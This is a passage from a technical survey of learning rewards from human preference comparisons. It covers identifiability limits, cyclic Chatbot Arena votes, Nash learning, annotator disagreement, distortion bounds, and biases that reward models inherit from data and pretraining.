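Xing proves that neither collecting more labels nor fitting a richer model can recover the real differences on its own, because reward, attention and defaults affect choices only through their combined log odds. For example, suppose C is the best of the three answers, with real values of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, and people pay full attention (a = 1). Defaults of 1.4 in favour of A over B, 2.4 in favour of A over C and 3.0 in favour of B over C would then produce exactly the percentages in the table. This account is implausible, but no number of further choices could refute it.

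If we rule out defaults, a majority for A means that A is better, but the sizes of the differences remain unknown. Any values that agree with the direction of every majority will fit, because we can set each pair's multiplier to match the size of its majority. This is worse than the problem with choice sharpness, because each pair has its own unknown instead of all pairs sharing one. A Bayesian prior over rewards would produce an estimate, but the prior would determine how that estimate separates attention from value.

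Even if a developer knew a and could exclude defaults, learning about hidden differences would take many labels. Suppose the true gap between two answers is δ and the developer only wants to know which is better. When aδ is small, people choose the better answer about 1/2 + aδ/4 of the time. The random error in a share estimated from n labels is about 1/(2√n), so n has to be of the order of 1/(a²δ²) to distinguish that share from 1/2. By Xing's exact bound, getting the direction right 95% of the time takes at least 3.24/(a²δ²) labels, so halving attention quadruples the minimum. With a gap of 1, the minimum is 324 labels at a = 0.1 and 32,400 at a = 0.01.

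This complicates how developers choose which pairs to send to annotators. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a label gives the most information about the gap when the choice is near 50–50, so it makes sense to ask about those pairs. In Xing's model, that information is multiplied by a². A pair may split evenly because nobody can see the difference. In the extreme case of a = 0, each label is a coin toss, and a developer who pays for more of them learns nothing about quality.

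Pairwise comparisons also miss whether people who like one answer tend to like another. Suppose that every pair among three answers splits 50–50 in two populations. In the first, people who like A also like B, perhaps because both are short and C is long. In the second, tastes for the three answers are unrelated. If people picked their favourite of the three, C would get nearly half of the first population and a third of the second. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove for a standard model with normally distributed utilities that pairwise comparisons cannot identify these correlations, however many are collected, but choices of the best out of three can. The correlations matter for predicting what a person will like from their earlier choices, which a single shared score cannot do.

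### Do real votes fail the test?

Xing applied the loop test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Here the items compared are whole models rather than single answers. Xing started with 57,477 contests, dropped the ties, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The pairs form a network with 43 independent loops.

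Some loops will fail to sum to zero by chance, so Xing simulated 2,000 data sets of the same size in which a score was exactly right. On average, 2.5% of the variation in the simulated log odds (the weighted sum of their squares) was cyclic, meaning that no score could represent it. In the real votes the share was 4.2%, a level that only about 8 in 1,000 simulations reached (p = 0.008). A single score per model is therefore not quite right for these data. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives an example of an outright circle among three early open models in raw win rates from an Arena data set, though one model in the data still beat all the others. Raw win rates can produce such circles by chance, so Xing's comparison with simulations is more convincing.

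The loss in the Arena votes is small, however. The best score loses 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed percentages, or about 0.0013 bits after Xing allows for noise. In the three-answer example, the loss is about 0.06 bits and the cyclic share is 31%. That example proves that a reversal is possible, but the Arena votes are, on average, far from that case.

The votes also do not show that attention is the cause. Xing points out that pooling voters can create loops by itself. If one person ranks three answers X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, each person is consistent, yet two-thirds of them prefer X to Y, two-thirds Y to Z and two-thirds Z to X. Pooling different prompts can do the same. The cyclic share was largest on coding questions, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%. That difference could be chance (p = 0.088), but it would fit the idea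 that people struggle to check code. There was no excess on mathematical questions, even though checking mathematics also takes effort.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a much larger analysis using 1.8 million Arena votes, found a clearer pattern that complicates the attention explanation. Like Xing's model, it gave each type of pair its own multiplier. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied, and votes between different sizes of one generation were 1.26 times as decisive. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. The paper presents this as evidence against Xing's account, under which pairs that are hard to tell apart should look less decisive. That seems too strong, because Xing's formula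 allows a high multiplier for near-copies, which may be easy to judge because they differ in so few places, as with the two drafts above. But since the formula allows any multiplier for any pair, it does not predict this result and gains little support from it.

Correcting for these multipliers barely changed the order of the leaderboard, since about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a company that wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. It might also matter for reward models, because developers often compare two outputs sampled from the same model, but Bakshi and colleagues do not settle this. In an older data set of human choices between summaries, pairs from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive, but the training portion alone did not show the effect.

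### Predicting choices without a score

A single score cannot represent loops in people's preferences, but a developer can instead train a network to predict the choice itself. This preference model takes the prompt and both answers and estimates the chance that people prefer the first. It can represent any table of percentages. However, fully ranking K answers takes on the order of K² predictions instead of K scores, and the prediction can change when the two answers swap places.

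Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both drawbacks by giving each answer a short list of numbers in place of one. In the simplest case there are two, so that each answer is an arrow on a plane, and the log odds of answer i over answer j are

v₁(i) v₂(j) − v₂(i) v₁(j).

Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the result. Three arrows of equal length that point 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each answer beats the next by the same margin, as in rock, paper, scissors. If the second number is the same for all answers, the formula reduces to a difference between two scores, so Bradley–Terry is a special case. With enough numbers per answer, the model can fit any pattern of log odds. On data sets that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cyclic preferences, the model was almost always right, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing.

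This extra flexibility has been less useful on real data. Bakshi and colleagues tested a model of this type on Arena votes it had not seen, and it improved the average loss by less than 0.02%. On pairs of models that were new to it, it did worse than plain scores. The loops in those votes are probably too faint to learn from the votes alone.

Without a score, the policy also has no single number to raise. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, replaces that number with a game between two policies. Each policy answers the same prompt, and its payoff is the chance that people prefer its answer. The aim is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium of the game. In the three-answer example, which the fitted score got wrong, that policy always gives A, because A beats both alternatives. If preferences run in a circle,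 with each answer beating the next two-thirds of the time, the equilibrium policy gives each of the three a third of the time.

In practice, the game includes the usual KL penalty for both players, which also guarantees exactly one equilibrium. At each training step, the current policy and a rival each write an answer. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that the current policy's answer would win. Munos and colleagues recommend using a blend of the current policy and the base policy as the rival. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the policy's distance from the equilibrium then shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

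Munos and colleagues tried this on summarisation, with a large language model as the judge. The best version beat an ordinary RLHF model in 60% of comparisons. A version trained only to beat the starting model did so 94% of the time but won 15% of comparisons with the RLHF model, so it matters which model a version is trained to beat. They warn against using the experiment to rank the two methods, because the results also depend on the quality of the reward and preference models.

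The two methods can disagree even when a score fits perfectly. In another of their examples, answers X, Y and Z have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and a policy can either always give Z or give X two-thirds of the time and Y one-third. The mixture has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, but Z wins 50.5% of comparisons with it. This happens because Z usually beats X, and Y's large lead over the other answers raises the mixture's average score more than its win rate. It isn't obvious whether the policy should aim for a higher average score or for winning more comparisons.

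If loops in ordinary preference data are as faint as in the Arena votes, representing them will usually bring only a modest improvement. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show that when the part of the preferences that no score can represent is small, Nash learning ends up close to an RLHF solution. They add that Nash learning prepares for the worst possible rival, which may be needlessly pessimistic for a model that will face users rather than opponents. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning to diffusion models, which generate images.

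Nash learning also does not recover what people failed to notice. Xing observes that a general preference model estimates people's choices, and that it is an open question whether those choices identify the real difference. Suppose the answer with the dangerous dose reads slightly better and 52% of people choose it. A perfect preference model would predict 52%, and without a KL penalty the equilibrium between the two answers would be to give the dangerous one every time.

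## Whose preferences does the score represent when people disagree?

A reward model learns from many people's comparisons, but its input doesn't include who made each one. If an answer wins 60% of the time, it gets the same score whether every annotator slightly favors it or three-fifths strongly like it and the rest strongly dislike it. How much this matters depends on how often people disagree, and on whether they disagree out of carelessness or because they want different things.

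### How much do annotators disagree?

The public versions of two preference data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, originally contained only labels combined across annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual labels in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers called a pair divisive if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference, which was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

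Three of the researchers then read samples of the divisive pairs and noted the likely causes. One pair could have several.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

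Only the disagreements in the last row come close to annotator error. They involve false or garbled answers whose faults some annotators missed or did not mind. The paper concludes that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than noise.

That conclusion is plausible, but the method favours it. A reader can find a sensible reason for almost any disagreement, including an accidental one, and the list has no category for annotators who would choose differently on another day. In the small retest reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choices about as often as someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time. Four annotators with identical tastes who wavered that much would all agree on only 41% of pairs (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴). To separate wavering from real differences, researchers would need the same people to judge the same pairs more than once. The distinction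 matters because a model can learn systematic variation between annotators but not random variation, as *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of systematic differences because it records who the annotators are. The team recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who put their own questions to 21 language models and rated up to four answers at a time. The models' ranking depended on whose ratings the team counted. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among people from Africa. Some of this variation is chance, since even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings. Some may also come from people in different places asking about different things, but ratings still differed among people who had asked practically the same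 question, such as whether God exists.

In Kirk and colleagues' American sample, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. They also simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the whole population slightly better, on average, than those chosen by representative panels, but suited non-white Americans less well.

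Ordinary reward models score divisive pairs of answers much as they score pairs that annotators agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, which use a five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, 0.86 when most of them called it a tie, and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions.

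### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's feedback but is not given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or the criterion the annotator was applying. In the paper's model, each person has a utility for every output and always chooses the one with the higher utility, but the learner receives only the percentage of people who chose each output.

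"Distributional Preference Learning" proves that if developers sample pairs of outputs uniformly, the fitted score ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average chance of being preferred to each of the others. At the best fit, each output's predicted average equals its real one. A higher score raises an output's predicted chance against every other output, so if A scores higher than B, A has the higher predicted average and therefore the higher real one. The proof works for any set of percentages showing how often people prefer one output to another, including a set that pools people who want opposite things.

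Another way to calculate an output's Borda count is to find the share of outputs that each person ranks below it, then average those shares. The result depends on where each person ranks the output, not on how much utility they get from it. Someone who desperately needs a certain answer therefore adds no more to its score than someone who ranks it first by a slight margin.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit of utility if the chatbot leaves the grant out, and the other 20% lose 20. Users prefer the version without the grant in 80% of comparisons, so its fitted score is higher by 1.39, the natural logarithm of 80/20. But leaving the grant out lowers average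 utility by 3.2 units (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2).

The score would do better if people chose less reliably. Suppose that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, and that leaving out the grant is a gain of 1 for the well-off students and a loss of 20 for the others. With a choice sharpness β of 1, the well-off students choose to leave it out 73% of the time and the others almost never do, so leaving it out wins 58% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, the two groups leave it out 52% and 12% of the time, so it wins only 44% of comparisons and mentioning the grant scores higher. When choices are this random, how often people choose an answer depends on how much they care about it, whereas sharp choices give the small gain and the large loss one vote each.

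The fitted score can rank outputs correctly by average utility even when people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it does so if people's departures from the average are independent and equally spread for every output. The ranking can go wrong when some people care far more than others about particular outputs. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the right order from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

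Average utility is a debatable target. Adding one student's gain to another's loss assumes that we can measure both in the same units. A learner that gave full weight to the intensity of preferences would give the most influence to people with the most extreme ones, which the paper warns could be quite dangerous. In the grant example, the extreme preference comes from real need, but a learner can't distinguish need from fanaticism using comparisons alone.

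The connection to voting also means that annotators can gain by misreporting. Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer. Of the annotators, 60% prefer short to medium and medium to long. The other 40% prefer medium to long and long to short. If everybody is honest, the average win rates are:

- short: 60% against medium and 60% against long, an average of 60%;
- medium: 40% against short and 100% against long, an average of 70%;
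- long: 40% against short and 0% against medium, an average of 20%.

The medium answer gets the highest score. But if the people who like short answers pretend to prefer long answers to medium ones, the medium answer's average falls to 40%, the long answer's rises to 50%, and the short answer comes first with 60%. Just over a fifth of all annotators would be enough, so not everyone who likes short answers has to lie. To try this, people need some idea of what others prefer and a reason to care about the result. A contractor paid by the hour probably has neither, but an organised group of users might have both.

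### How much average utility can be lost?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use a quantity called distortion, adapted from voting theory, to measure how much average utility a method can lose. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility. They assume that each person's utilities range from 0 to 1 and that everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness β.

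If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

however many users there are. This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues consider that quite reasonable for a worst case.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons give no information about which answer is best. Take β = 5 and a prompt with 100 possible answers. One special answer has a utility of 1 for 19.9% of users and 0 for everyone else. Each of the other 99 answers has a utility of 0 for that minority and 0.1 for the majority. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority picks it 99% of the time and the majority rejects it 62% of the time. These effects cancel, and users are indifferent among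 the other answers, so every pair splits 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.199, compared with 0.080 for each of the others, but no method can find it from these comparisons except by luck. This happens because the logistic function is steepest at zero, so many people's weak preferences can cancel a few people's strong ones.

If each user made several comparisons, a method might detect that some users always choose the same answer. Neither RLHF nor Nash learning uses this information, and the bound still applies to both.

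Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, matches the bound exactly, but RLHF does not. Without a KL limit, RLHF picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is at least roughly β when β is large. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove that the Borda count's distortion is at most twice the bound above, so it is at most 5.1 at β = 5. They also show that choosing whichever answer the most people rank first can be far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in β if there are enough answers.

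A limit on the KL divergence from the base policy can make RLHF's worst case exponentially worse. The following example adapts the construction of Gölz and colleagues, with β = 5 and nearly all comparisons pitting A or B against C:

| Output | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
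| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

A few people like B very much, so B does slightly better than A against C and gets the higher score. This does harm when the base policy almost never produces C and the KL limit keeps the trained policy close to it. That leaves A and B, and RLHF favours B, which has less than a sixth of A's average utility. Nash learning compares A and B directly and selects A, which 71% of people prefer. When the minority is the worst size for RLHF, RLHF loses a factor of nearly 9 in average utility at β = 5 and about 640 at β = 10.

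These are worst cases, from populations designed to mislead the method, and do not estimate what a typical chatbot loses. The theory also treats one prompt at a time and leaves out how a network generalises between prompts. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, narrows the exponential result further by tracing it to a mismatch between the outputs in the comparisons and those the base policy produces. Output C is an example, because it dominated the comparisons although the base policy almost never produced it. The paper covers RLHF with clipped rewards, where developers cap the fitted scores before training the policy. When the comparisons come from the base policy itself, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning, though possibly with a larger constant. With a mismatch, the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch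 is extreme.

An extreme mismatch seems unlikely for InstructGPT because its developers mostly compared outputs of their own fine-tuned models. The warning applies more to developers who reuse comparisons of another model's outputs.

### Scores that keep the disagreement

One response is to let the reward model represent the disagreement instead of averaging it away. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, the model gives each output a range of possible utilities. In the simpler version, this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The predicted chance that A beats B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds one from B's:

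Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ converts its argument to a probability, much as the logistic function does. If two answers split evenly, the model can't tell from that pair alone whether they are equally good or whether people are divided. Other pairs can reveal the difference. An answer that sometimes loses even to very poor ones, and sometimes beats very good ones, probably has a wide spread.

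They tested the idea on comparisons that Anthropic had collected under two sets of instructions. Half of the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half recorded which was less harmful. When a developer pools the two halves, the instruction becomes hidden context. The method detected this without seeing the instructions. In the version that uses a normal distribution, the outputs accounted for 89% of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data.

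The team then checked whether jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, led each reward model to score the harmful answer above a safe one. The distributional model in this table is a second version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of utility values.

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
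|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52% | 73% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 4% | 50% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25% | 68% |
| Distributional, scored by the average | Both | 32% | 66% |
| Distributional, scored by the 1st percentile | Both | 13% | 66% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its utility distribution, which is close to its worst plausible utility. Keeping the distribution did not help by itself, because scoring answers by their average utility did worse than the ordinary model. Instructions for cutting down a stop sign are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other, so their distribution is wide and its 1st percentile is low. The experiment tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained on them. A developer who knew which standard each label used could train a separate score for each, so the method is most useful when nobody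 recorded that information.

Scoring by a low percentile also gives a lot of influence to the people who dislike an answer most. That seems right for stop signs, but if a few per cent of annotators objected to any answer about contraception, the same rule would steer the chatbot away from the subject. A developer can tell from a wide spread of scores that people are divided, but not whose view should count. Zhang and colleagues use their distributional model for the more modest task of flagging pairs of answers that divide annotators. It scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models at distinguishing these pairs from ones annotators agreed on, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

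### Different answers for different people

A chatbot can give different users different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example in which half of users value only one answer and half value only another. A policy that chooses between the answers with the same probabilities for every user has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that can distinguish the two groups achieves 1.

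Groups usually overlap, which makes this harder. Someone can be young, a parent and an expert. Running Nash learning separately for every combination of groups would leave most combinations with little data, since ten groups can produce 1,024 of them. Brodkey and colleagues instead maintain one mixture of answers for each group. A user receives a weighted blend of the mixtures for the groups they belong to, and each comparison updates the mixtures and weights of all those groups. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single mixture for that group. If almost all members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows that answer, the group's distortion approaches 1.

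One test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The ratings served as utilities, and the learner saw only one simulated comparison per person. Of the six overlapping groups, one included everyone and the others were defined by characteristics such as age, coffee expertise and working from home. For the group that did worst in each run, the average distortion was 1.08 with the group-based method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning.

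However, serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, which is better than ordinary Nash learning and not much worse than the new method. Learning one policy for everybody had raised average utility but lowered it for several groups. In a second study, the new method beat random choice by much more, scoring 1.07 against 1.74, but a language model playing different personas supplied the ratings, and two of the six possible answers were false. The team also chose the coffee groups by judgement, after seeing some of the data. The experiments support the idea for small, fixed sets of options, but nobody has yet shown the same gain for a chatbot writing free text.

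Brodkey and colleagues describe two other methods, which make different compromises. One predicts a new group's preferences from a few examples. The other, Group Robust Preference Optimization, minimises the training loss of whichever group has the largest loss. It can neglect a group that is easy to fit, because that group's loss may be below average but still far above the lowest it could reach.

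Personalising the score takes more data. In the method of Brodkey and colleagues, the precision of a group's estimate depends on how many comparisons its own members supply. An equally precise estimate for a group that makes up 1% of users therefore requires about a hundred times as many comparisons in total as one for the whole population. Somebody must also specify the groups in advance, and the system must know each user's membership, which can be sensitive, when it answers. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes and banned attempts to identify participants, but still warn of privacy risks because people had discussed personal and controversial matters.

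People also disagree about when a system should apply a preference. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether models that remember a user's preferences ignore them when they are inappropriate, for instance when a preferred style would set the wrong tone or distract from the task. Three annotators judged each case, and the benchmark kept only the cases on which all three agreed. This excluded cases such as a distinctive format in formal correspondence, which some readers find clearer and others find improper.

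Some preferences are poor candidates for personalisation. Kirk and colleagues mention people who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them, and people whose wishes conflict with the interests of others. Helping a user with a crime, for example, affects someone outside the conversation, so the decision to help can't depend only on what the user wants. The developer needs one rule for everybody on such questions, and a representative group may have a better claim to set it than whichever annotators the company hired.

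Even where personalising is appropriate, it may add less than it seems to. In the student-aid example, mentioning the grant to everyone is 3.2 units per student better than leaving it out, and it requires no personal data. Mentioning it only to low-income students would add another 0.8, but the chatbot would first have to learn each student's family income.

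## What do trained reward models respond to in practice?

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, one that has already learned from a vast amount of text. Its scores can reflect what annotators valued, surface features that happened to accompany their choices, and associations learned during pretraining. Researchers look for these influences by searching preference data for patterns and by having reward models score carefully chosen answers.

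### Patterns in people's choices

An early concern was that reward models prefer longer answers. By 2024, work by Singhal and colleagues and others had made this preference well known, and some researchers blamed reward models for the wordiness of chatbots trained with RLHF. Christian, Kirk and colleagues note in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) that the bias generally appeared even after developers balanced the data. The bias is hard to interpret because longer answers often do contain more useful information.

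Researchers can test for a length bias only if they already suspect one. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features nobody had thought to test. They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder reduced each difference to about four active features out of a possible 32. A language model described each feature, such as "uses emojis", and a logistic regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

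They applied this to seven data sets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. In the table, Community Alignment is a data set in which one model wrote four answers that deliberately reflected different values, and the Reddit data record users' preferences among comments.

| Data set | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
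| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
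| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |

People favoured structured formatting across the data sets, but their response to confidence and tone depended on the setting. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. Developers commonly pool these data sets, which trains a single reward model on contradictory preferences.

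The features correlate with preferences, and some, such as answering the question directly, are good reasons to prefer an answer. A handful per pair achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also compared the features with annotators' written explanations. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

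In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Annotators probably preferred other answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these sensible choices might score answers about sustainability lower even when a user asks about it.

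### From the data into the score

Movva and colleagues showed that such patterns affect a reward model's scores. They trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena votes, where people often chose an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. On safety questions with one right answer out of four, the model picked the right one 8.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs that most strongly showed this pattern raised its accuracy to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other kinds of question.

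*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a small open reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons with an earlier version not trained on them. GPT-4 marked the texts for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the score. Training shifted the score towards what the developers intended. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points before training and raised it by 2.09 afterwards, while eloquence still added 0.81 points, down from 1.40.

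The trained model disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs it was trained on. Some of these disagreements are probably due to doubtful labels rather than model errors. Annotators often disagree with one another, and GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two texts in 73% of Anthropic's pairs. Where GPT-4 did prefer one text, it agreed with the annotator on only 34% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got "wrong", compared with 86% of those that both got right.

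To test the effect of tone, Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1% of the answer pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only positive tone had a significant effect. Making the rejected answer sound more positive raised the odds of a new disagreement by 12%, and making the chosen answer sound less positive raised them by 13%. The effects are small, and the reward model has only 435 million parameters, so they are weak evidence of how large the problem is in current systems.

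Larger reward models have had worse trouble with style. According to *RightDiff* (2026), a reward model does well on the RM-Bench test only if it scores substance above style. In results collected by *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork chose correctly in only 42% of the hard comparisons, which is worse than chance. The best model in Skywork's newer series reached 93.5%, so learning from comparisons does not inevitably produce this bias. But another model in that series, with the same number of parameters, scored 70%. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used that weaker model to train its policy and added a length penalty.

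### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Studies of existing answers can miss how a reward model would score answers that nobody wrote. Christian, Kirk and colleagues therefore had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers had built the ten models on two families of language model, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, whose vocabularies contain about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens respectively.

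Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code, but also to "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in unsafe, rejected answers, and that the reward model therefore learns to penalise the words themselves.

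They also compared the scores with 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website that asks which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. On average, a reward model ordered about 65% of pairs the same way as the visitors, while two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. Out of some 7,500 items, visitors ranked "Universe" first and "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked "Universe" around 320th and "Black people" around 6,600th. One model put "Sports bra" first. The visitors were not a representative sample, and a single word out of context is an odd thing to score. Still, these were among the highest-ranked open reward models of the time.

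The reward models tended to score common words higher than rare ones. For some questions, most of the models still did so after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was. A word's frequency has no obvious bearing on whether it is a good answer, but it is very important when a language model learns to predict text. This suggested that pretraining still influenced the scores.

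### Values inherited from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up on this suspicion in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They again asked ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They grouped the answers using a word list from psychology that separates words about agency, or individual goals ("success", "freedom"), from words about communion, or relationships ("love", "friends").

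When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the models differ in what they value. The difference was medium-sized. The ten highest-scoring tokens for the Llama-based models included, on average, 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so these models lean towards agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models, which averaged five communion words and no agency words.

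Different developers had trained these reward models, often on different data, so the underlying language model was not the only possible cause. The team therefore examined the language models themselves. Llama ranked agency words higher by probability than Gemma did, and communion words lower, even in versions that had only been pretrained.

They also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. As in DPO, the log ratio of two models' probabilities can serve as a reward, even if nobody trained one model from the other. To stop words that neither model would use from dominating, they weighted each word's log ratio by its average probability under the two models. When they compared two small models, "Freedom" scored highest of all the words and "Love" scored lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and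 the gap generally grew with model size.

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that the team trained themselves from Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With a second data set, they varied the amount from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data reduced the gap in both data sets, and roughly 100,000 pairs or more appeared necessary to mitigate it.

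Two exceptions make that figure a poor rule of thumb. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, and its gap with the other two did not close after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities. The team's own experiments used models of only two or three billion parameters and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which may have helped the old associations persist.

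Why do the comparisons not settle the matter? Let f(x, y) measure how much an answer appeals to freedom, and suppose that the two answers in every training pair appeal to it equally. Then the scores

r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c × f(x, y)

predict exactly the same choices for any number c, because the extra term cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The loss gives no reason to change c, so its value depends on where training started, which is the pretrained network. In real data a few pairs do differ in f, and these move c slowly. That would explain a gap that narrows with more data but may not close.

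The answers available to the policy, however, can differ in f, and when the KL weight is small, even a slight untested difference in the score can become a strong preference. The KL penalty is a second source of the same influence, since it keeps the policy's behavior close to that of a pretrained model.

How developers produce the answers therefore determines which values annotators can influence. Movva and colleagues found that the answers in PRISM, which came from many different models, differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content. Collecting more votes on pairs like PRISM's would reveal little about which content people prefer.

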